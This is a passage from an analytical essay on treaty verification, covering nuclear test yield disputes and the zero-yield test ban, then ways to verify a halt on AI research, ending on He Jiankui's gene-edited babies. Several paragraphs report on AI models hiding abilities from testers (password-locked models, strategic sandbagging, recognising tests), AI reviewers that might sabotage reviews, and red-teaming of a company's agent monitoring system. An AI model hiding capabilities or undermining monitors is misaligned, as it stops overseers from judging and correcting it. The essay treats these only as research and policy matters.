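*A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The values the US government used were secret, but published estimates of *B* are around 0.8, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.8 to the magnitude. The last term, *b*, corrects for geology. The American formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

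Because the scale is logarithmic, leaving out the correction multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(*b*/*B*). If *B* is 0.8, this factor is about 2.4 when *b* is 0.3 and about 3.2 when *b* is 0.4.

| Correction needed | Estimate for a 150-kiloton Soviet test, with no correction | Estimate with half the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 360 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 410 kilotons | 250 kilotons |
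| 0.40 | 470 kilotons | 270 kilotons |

American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock is also cold, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The last column of the table is close to what happened. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure they didn't underestimate a Soviet test. They accepted more false positives to get fewer false negatives, which was a defensible choice for a warning system. But officials then treated the results as evidence of cheating. The Carter administration had already complained to Moscow in private, and for most of the 1980s the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Yields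 of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed these "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on the failure to account for geology.

Even with the right correction, some legal tests would have looked illegal. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country ran 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there would be a 92% chance that at least one measured 225 or more. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

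Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, which was technically possible but very misleading. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the chance of three such tests all measuring that low was about 1 in 64,000. A cheat could not know in advance whether random error would make the measurement too low or too high.

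Random error also shrinks when seismologists combine several kinds of wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But combining methods doesn't reduce an error they all share, and a wrong value of *b* shifts every estimate in the same direction. To correct that error, somebody had to measure a Soviet explosion in another way.

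### Measuring each other's bombs

The treaty had addressed this problem from the start by requiring each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate held back from ratifying, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The data would have helped to reduce that doubt.

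In 1988 the two governments finally agreed that each could measure one explosion at the other's test site. Scientists lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. They could then compare this figure with the seismic magnitude and work out the correction for that site. Radiochemical analysis of the debris would have been more accurate, but it might have revealed secrets about the bomb's design.

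In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, very close to the cable result. This supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had been complying. The American result was more embarrassing because the cable method, which the Reagan administration had promoted as more reliable than seismology, put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency reported a seismic estimate of 140. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, and they were probably right, since the cable method was accurate only to within a factor of about 1.3. The two countries had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

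In 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely", and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The joint experiment had helped, but so had the end of the Cold War. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had never been the main obstacle, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about seismology to delay a complete ban. They were not neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the congressional study that the administration attacked, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that wasting time on irrelevant monitoring techniques would make it easier to resist a complete ban. Calibration can settle an honest disagreement about measurement, but it does much less to persuade people who benefit from the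 disagreement.

### Zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but does not define "explosion". *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that all the countries that negotiated the treaty understood the term to mean an explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average, so the reaction grows. Weapons scientists may still blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as any chain reaction dies out.

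This "zero-yield" rule is precise, but nobody can check it from a distance. An experiment is legal if each splitting atom causes, on average, 0.99 others to split, and illegal if it causes 1.01. The illegal experiment may still release much less nuclear energy than the ordinary explosives around it, so its signal on a seismometer hundreds of kilometres away could not be distinguished from that of the legal one.

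The CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the treaty, has certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air and sample the air for radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) claimed that the organisation's system "can and will detect any" nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet. This overstated the system's capability, which Floyd described three months later as detecting explosions of at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

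The network can detect smaller explosions near old test sites, because analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Liang cites an estimate that it might then detect a few tens of tonnes or less. Decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, makes detection harder. The largest reduction in apparent yield on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and in harder rock the factor would be about 20 to 40. A 500-tonne explosion in a rock cavity could therefore look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes. In theory, the same factors would let a country disguise a test of 10 to 20 kilotons as one of 500 tonnes, but the Office of Technology Assessment did not think anyone could secretly build a cavity big and strong enough to muffle 10 kilotons.

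### Two small tremors

American officials have accused Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests since at least 2019, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that he accused Russia and China of secret tests, and that both countries deny it.

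On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, alleged that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its tests. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued the same day, Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quickly cited his reply to rebut the charge. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test and a magnitude of 2.75, and argued that the signal did not fit mining or an earthquake. Floyd (2026) then disclosed that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could tell from those data what had caused them.

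Floyd's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a tremor of unknown cause need not look like a nuclear test. But only the first seemed to clear China. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, calls the change unexplained and suggests that the organisation may have been in contact with Washington. The organisation would have done better to publish the two events and the limits of the data on the first day.

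A rough calculation shows why the signal proves so little. For hard rock like that in Kazakhstan, published formulas make *A* + *b* about 4.5. A magnitude of 2.75 then gives log₁₀ *Y* = (2.75 − 4.5) / 0.8, or about −2.2, which is between 6 and 7 tonnes. If somebody had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, its real yield would have been about 130 to 260 tonnes. The formula was not designed for explosions this small, and the rock at the Chinese site may differ. Even so, the same tremor could be a small chemical blast, a nuclear test of the size that American officials describe, or an earthquake. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion, but added that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

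On-site inspectors might find out more, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. These include the United States, Russia and China, so both the accuser and the accused are helping to delay inspections. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising such inspections in Namibia. The United States is also working on detecting tests from a distance. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that should help the country recognise muffled tests.

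### Does a small violation matter?

The events of 2026 support the view that a limit below the level of detection invites accusations. A government can easily make an accusation that an innocent country cannot disprove. The accusation can also become a reason to abandon the limit. China called the 2026 accusation a pretext for new American tests.

Defenders of the zero-yield rule reply that tests too small to detect are also too small to matter much. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, called verification effective if the United States could discover a *militarily significant* violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, monitors can miss violations that would not change the balance of power. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned similarly about the 150-kiloton limit. They thought one test somewhat above it might escape notice, but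 they expected to detect a series.

A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, assessed what a country could learn from hidden nuclear tests. An experiment barely above the threshold for a chain reaction would help mainly with safety and checking some simple designs. Explosions of up to 100 tonnes could help a country develop basic low-yield weapons. Between 100 tonnes and one kiloton, it could pursue better designs and prove that a compact weapon works. These gains are not trivial, especially at the upper end, but countries with large arsenals already have most of this knowledge. Developing a new high-yield weapon would normally take explosions that the network would detect.

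The record supports this defence more than it supports the first view. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, although the treaty is still not in force. *30 years later* (2026), by the anti-nuclear campaign group IPPNW, goes further and describes all the signatories as compliant, which nobody can know. But the ban has clearly stopped the large tests, and a higher limit would not have ended the accusations. The 150-kiloton limit was far above the level of detection and still led to a decade of accusations, because some tests will always fall close enough to a numerical limit to be disputed. A limit of zero at least avoids disputes over the size of an explosion that everyone agrees was nuclear.

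The main danger is that the accusations lead countries to resume large tests. If the United States resumed full-scale testing because it suspected China of a 200-tonne explosion, it would be committing a very significant violation in response to a suspected one of little military value.

### Small experiments in AI

The defence of the zero-yield rule depends on the most useful tests also being the easiest to detect. The same is partly true of AI. A training run 10% over a compute cap would probably produce a model only slightly better than a legal one, so a treaty could tolerate small overshoots, as the 150-kiloton agreement did.

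Small violations matter much more in AI research than in nuclear testing. The estimate that Scher cites suggests that developers can make important discoveries with only a few chips. A small AI experiment can reveal a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, so that a run that once broke the cap would fit under it, whereas a small nuclear test doesn't make later large tests harder to detect. The results of AI research are also easy to copy, while a country that secretly proves a new warhead design still has to build the warheads. Monitors who ignored small AI experiments could therefore miss the violations that matter most, so finding hidden projects is much more important than it was for nuclear tests.

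Joint calibration looks more promising. Poor elicitation is like the missing geological correction, because it makes every score too low and repeating the test won't reveal the error. American and Chinese testers could each examine the same openly available model and compare results. If one team found that the model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the other found only 30%, the difference would come from the testers, and both teams would learn how far to trust the weaker team's reports on other models.

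This comparison would not show how much both teams had missed. In 1988 scientists had the cable as a second measurement, but nobody has an equivalent for what a model can do. Researchers can create something similar by hiding an ability on purpose. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Since the trainers know how well such a model can perform, they can give it to testers without the password and measure how much of the ability the testers recover. The team found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover it. The ability might be harder to recover if a model hid it strategically, without researchers having trained it to.

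An AI calibration would also go out of date sooner. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so the 1988 measurements helped seismologists reassess earlier tests. But a new model may respond to different tools and instructions, and it may recognise that it is being tested. Testers would have to repeat the exercise for each generation of models without revealing either country's secrets.

Before accusing a rival of exceeding a capability limit, governments could run the same test on their own companies' models and count how many appear to exceed the limit. They could adopt this practice from the 150-kiloton dispute right away.

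## Checking AI developers and looking for secret projects

An AI experiment on a few chips gives off no signal that anyone could detect from far away, whereas even a muffled nuclear test shakes the ground a little. Inspectors enforcing a halt would therefore have to look at who is working on AI, what code they write, and what their chips are doing.

In his paper on research restrictions, Scher lists 28 ways to check AI developers and look for secret projects. He includes anything that would give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, so five of the 28 are forms of prevention, such as teaching researchers what the law says. He considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and hidden data centres. A known and generally law-abiding company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might do prohibited work alongside its permitted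 business. Scattered academics with little money might also continue prohibited research out of conviction, though Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find a completely new approach. Each kind of violator needs different checks, because an auditor working in OpenAI's offices would not find an army's hidden laboratory.

### Secret state projects

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. His model is the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Anyone who exposed a state project would risk much more than their career, so he also suggests offering asylum to the informant's family.

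Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the value of such a programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If *n* people know, and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year (*q* = 1%), a project of 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and a project of ten has about a 10% chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but those in the same project are influenced by the same things. In the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, fear of punishment made everyone less likely to talk. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior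 scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the programme's main organisation was founded.

Intelligence agencies can look for signs of secret projects without relying on whistleblowers, such as payments for chips and unusual hiring. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI (Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate), so a government could notice if many of them disappeared from public view. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency still reads the scientific literature as part of its monitoring.

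Intelligence agencies also sometimes report weapons that don't exist. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government that wrongly suspected a rival of building superintelligence might be at least as alarmed as the American and British governments were.

On-site inspections could settle some of these suspicions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve similar searches for AI projects. A search might find a lot of evidence, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results, but inspectors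 would first need to know which location to search.

### Known companies

Inspectors can examine much more at a company that has declared itself and agreed to monitoring. America's nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for the leading AI companies. But a handful of inspectors could not read everything that thousands of programmers and their AI agents write, so he ranks automated code review even higher. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only what bears on compliance. For instance, it could report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing the algorithm itself.

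Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs, and companies could adapt some of those tools to look for prohibited research. It is harder to assure outsiders that every review covers all the code. The reviewing system also has to be competent, difficult to trick and unlikely to sabotage the review, which is a demanding standard for an AI system in a regime that exists because people do not trust advanced AI. And an instruction to flag "research that leads to superintelligence" would be as unclear to the system as to a human referee.

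Some of Scher's other measures require little effort. At least five employees from different divisions of a company could regularly sign statements that no prohibited research is under way, much as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. He admits that this would not stop a highly competent adversary. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, which would make violations harder to excuse. If inspectors then found prohibited work, they could easily tell whether they had misjudged a registered plan or somebody had bypassed the register.

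### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors use an automated reviewer on 1,000 research projects, of which 10 break the rules. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of lawful projects. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of the flagged projects are violations. In general, if a fraction *p* of projects are violations, and the reviewer catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are true is

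*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when fewer projects break the rules. If only one project in 1,000 does, fewer than 2% of the alarms are true.

A second check on the flagged projects helps a great deal. If it is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 8 violations and 2 or 3 lawful projects remain flagged, and the two checks together will have missed about 2 of the original 10 violations. But if the first reviewer flagged a lawful project because its code was unusual, a similar reviewer may well flag it again. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as interviewing the researchers.

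Scher also lists lie detectors, which could implicate many innocent people without a good second check. In 2003 America's National Research Council worked through an example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, took a polygraph test. Even on optimistic assumptions about its accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Scher argues that even an unreliable signal could be a reason to investigate further. That is true only if the investigation takes few resources and does not ruin anyone, and an accusation of secretly building superintelligence could easily end a career.

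### Evaluators inside the companies

Until this year, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through the same kind of access that customers have. They could learn how a model behaved but little about how the company used it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

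METR tried this first, in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

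In September, Amodei and Altman promised evaluators access similar to employees'. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who are independent of the companies, publish their methods and findings, and are protected from retaliation. They also asked companies to bring in several organisations with different views and give them the access that senior staff have for similar work.

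Anthropic has gone furthest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact the evidence, as it did with the report on the speed of its research, but METR was able to disclose the redactions. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The forum's letter asks for evaluators who have no other significant business with AI companies. Accenture makes money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it would have to show that it is independent enough.

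OpenAI began more cautiously. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

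Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

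These restrictions may be tolerable in a voluntary pilot about alignment, but they would badly weaken a check on compliance with a halt. Auditors most need to speak privately with employees who know about prohibited work. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would learn of the contact first and could then decline to confirm what the employee had disclosed. Apollo could publish that OpenAI had declined, which would help somewhat.

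No halt was in force in 2026, so none of that year's evaluators was looking for prohibited research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later check whether companies were keeping promises to slow down. They recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every three months, and reporting the most serious unresolved problems to a government body. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies largely ignore the findings when deciding what to build.

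### What the chips are doing

Inspectors can also monitor AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the power used by one H100 chip to that used by an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town. He also estimates, speculatively, that only about three factories worldwide make the main component of advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

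Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are used for. One approach is for the owner to declare each job, for inspectors to rerun samples on computers that both sides trust, and for the owner then to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This requires nearly complete records. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 98% of them, the other 2% could still supply about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed. That is half the amount at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit a training run, so the unrecorded chip-hours from two such months could be enough for a prohibited run.

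Scher prefers reviewing the training code run on declared chips. Someone who found a better training method in a hidden laboratory would need a large cluster to benefit fully from it. Most large clusters would be under inspection, so a reviewer could spot the unfamiliar method there. This check cannot detect training on undeclared chips, but it makes a secret discovery much less useful.

Inspectors would also need to know whether people were using existing models to do prohibited research. AI companies already run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to catch users who ask for help with crimes, and could easily extend them to AI research. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers check all use of the models. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the software that is supposed to stop people copying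 films and music, which Scher admits has a poor record.

### Gains that nobody can explain

During a halt, AI models should stop getting better, or improve only in ways that inspectors already know about. If tests show an unexpected jump, somebody may have trained a model for longer than permitted or found a better method. Inspectors can run this check without knowing what the prohibited research was, because they only need access to the model.

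METR's work at Anthropic shows what such an investigation might be like. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration there. METR also thought that other factors had probably mattered more than help from AI in late 2025. So even with unusually good access, over 11 weeks, investigators could rule out one obvious cause but only estimate how much the others contributed. Inspectors testing a rival country's model from outside would know far less.

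Inspectors would also have to rule out innocent explanations for a gain in a model's abilities, such as better elicitation. Scher adds that researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it. He concludes that an unexplained gain can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation, which seems right. Finding no gain proves even less, because the inspectors may never have seen the secret project's model.

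### Eight chips

Checks on declared companies and chips miss people who have not declared anything, and AI research can be done on a very small scale. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and uses the papers that introduced them to estimate how much computing they took. It estimates that about half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The hardware behind the transformer had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

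A university department or a small company could easily afford eight H100s, which by Scher's comparison use about as much electricity as eight homes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world. This is the main obstacle to verifying a ban on AI research, because scattered researchers could work at this scale, and so could a government exploring new ideas in secret.

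"About half" is a rough figure. Papers seldom mention failed experiments, so the research used more computing than Barnett could count. But the researchers had little reason to limit their computing and might have managed with less. He could not include unpublished innovations from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, or improvements to the later stages of training. He also counted every innovation equally, although a few probably account for much of the progress.

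Among the innovations Barnett studied, the amount of hardware researchers used roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and a project that size would be much easier to find. But he warns that researchers used more hardware partly because they had more. If a moratorium made chips scarce, they would probably run smaller experiments and look for ideas they could test that way.

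### When AI does the research

So far, a secret project has needed experts as well as chips. Experts are easier to detect, because their colleagues may notice what they are doing, their pay may be traced, and they may decide to report the project. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a project will need only chips and a capable model. If AI agents did the work of 90 people in a project of 100, the chance of a whistleblower in the earlier example would fall from 63% to about 10% a year. The remaining ten people could also produce far more than before. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the agents might not add much to the project's physical footprint.

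Scher suggests preventing this by keeping AI systems from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on research tests. That is harder now that AI systems complete about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Governments could still try to stop models that are good at AI research from spreading, but Scher doubts that any company's security would withstand a determined state.

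One advantage of automation for inspectors is that few people would object to a company recording everything its AI agents write, whereas many would object to it recording everything its employees say. If AI does most of the research at declared companies, inspectors could monitor most of it without spying on anyone.

Secret projects are also limited by the need to test ideas at scale. People in the industry report that many ideas that work well in small experiments fail in large ones. A hidden laboratory with eight chips might produce a long list of promising methods without knowing which would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect. How much this helps enforcement depends on how much computing power limits frontier research, and Scher notes that researchers disagree about that. Better AI researchers might also learn to predict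 from small experiments which ideas would scale.

### Combining weak checks

Since no single check is good enough, Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three involve hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three involve people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Scher's list is wider and also covers research plans, chip factories and the code itself. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their scheme would help most with large training runs and least with small experiments.

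According to both papers, checks involving people could start soon, but the hardware is far from ready. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most other technical methods needed years of work.

| Check | Mainly useful against | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
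| Whistleblower rewards, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects | Yes |
| Signed statements from employees | Known companies | Yes |
| Resident auditors | Known companies | Yes, though the first programmes are small |
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Large declared sites | Yes, if governments allow access |
| Tests for unexplained gains | Anyone whose models inspectors can test | Yes, but only as a reason to investigate |
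| Automated code review | Known companies | Partly, because outsiders cannot yet confirm that it covers everything |
| Monitoring devices and security features for chips | Large declared sites | No |

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If three independent checks each catch 30% of violations, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.7³, or about 34%. Together they therefore catch about 66%, and six such checks would catch about 88%.

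The checks catch fewer secret projects if they tend to fail together. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, and each check has a 50% chance of catching a careless project and a 10% chance of catching a careful one. Each check still catches 30% on average, but the three together now catch about 57%. They find 88% of the careless projects and only 27% of the careful ones, which are probably more dangerous. If all three checks always caught the same projects, together they would catch only 30%.

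Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is plausible for a power sensor and a whistleblower but less so for the three layers that involve people. A government that intimidates its scientists will get fewer whistleblowers, less candid interviews and fewer spies in its laboratories. The hardware layers also share a weakness, because inspectors can attach devices only to chips they have found.

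Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of lawful projects, about 14% get at least one alarm, or around 140 of the 990 lawful projects in the earlier example. Inspectors could wait until at least two checks agree, but they would then miss more violations. If each check catches 30% of violations, at least two of the three would catch only about 22%.

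### The price of looking

Scher's measures include tracking software on researchers' work devices and, if that is not enough, secure offices where phones are banned. Inspectors might also review papers before publication, in a field where people often share their code openly. He estimates that the number of people with relevant skills could range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Tracking software would be a reasonable condition of employment for a few thousand people, but requiring it for tens of millions would be mass surveillance.

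Companies also worry that evaluators will learn their secrets. An evaluator who works in the building will see more, sometimes by accident, than one who tests a model from outside. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. These familiar precautions are less reassuring when the inspectors work for a rival government. Automated review could help, because a foreign inspector would see only the finding, not the code.

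The worst danger is deliberate abuse. A government that could read researchers' messages and search their computers in the name of AI safety could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents. Scher lists repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks. The danger depends on how much new power a measure gives officials, which is little for a whistleblower programme and a great deal for chips that an authority can switch off remotely. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such shutdown, and would limit monitoring to very large collections of chips so that most people and companies never encounter it.

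That limit is good for privacy, but it leaves small clusters unchecked, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied could have come from those. Checking them too would mean searching universities and small businesses everywhere, which is close to the "exhaustive surveillance state" that Max Hodak warned about. As long as a discovery made on eight chips needs thousands more to become dangerous, it seems better to leave small clusters unchecked and watch the large ones closely. If that stopped being true, governments would face a much harder choice between privacy and enforcement.

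## Why people comply when violations are hard to prove

A moratorium can survive weak inspections if few people want to break it. Nobody inspected the biologists who stopped work in 1974, yet no violation became known. People may keep such a rule because they share the fear behind it, or because they could lose their reputation, funding, job or freedom if they broke it.

Suppose that somebody who breaks a rule gains *g* if nobody finds out and loses *F* if caught, and that the chance of being caught is *q*. On average, cheating brings in (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*, so it does not pay when

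*q* > *g* / (*g* + *F*).

If *F* is four times *g*, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter a cheat. If *g* is nine times *F*, the chance has to be above 90%, and six independent checks that each catch 30% of violations would together catch only about 88%.

Courts and employers can raise *F*. A journal that refuses to publish forbidden work lowers *g*, because a scientist gains little from a discovery that nobody will acknowledge. Funders can refuse to pay for the forbidden work or for the violator's other research. A scientist who believes that an experiment could cause a disaster may see no gain in running it, and so comply without being monitored.

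### The 2015 statement on edited babies

Since 2015, scientists have relied on these pressures to stop anyone from making genetically edited babies. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. The editing tool CRISPR made this fairly easy, but it sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place or edits only some of an embryo's cells. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that doctors can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing before they implant it. So they cannot confirm that the other cells are sound.

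In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee and Paul Berg sat on it, 41 years after both had signed the letter on recombinant DNA. *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the committee's statement, called it "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use of germline editing until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that it was appropriate. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

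In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were also "necessarily vague". It did not call for an international ban. The forbidden act was easy to recognise, but the committee could not punish anyone for it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in March 2017. Eight couples enrolled, according to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019). The men had HIV, and the plan was to disable the gene CCR5 in the embryos to make the children resistant to the virus. There was little medical reason for this, because the clinic could already stop the fathers from passing on HIV by washing the sperm.

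In November 2018, days before a second summit in Hong Kong, a reporter found He Jiankui's gene-editing project in a Chinese registry of clinical trials, where he had posted it himself. Twin girls from the project had been born the month before. In one of them, the editing had not changed both copies of the gene, so she would not be protected from HIV.

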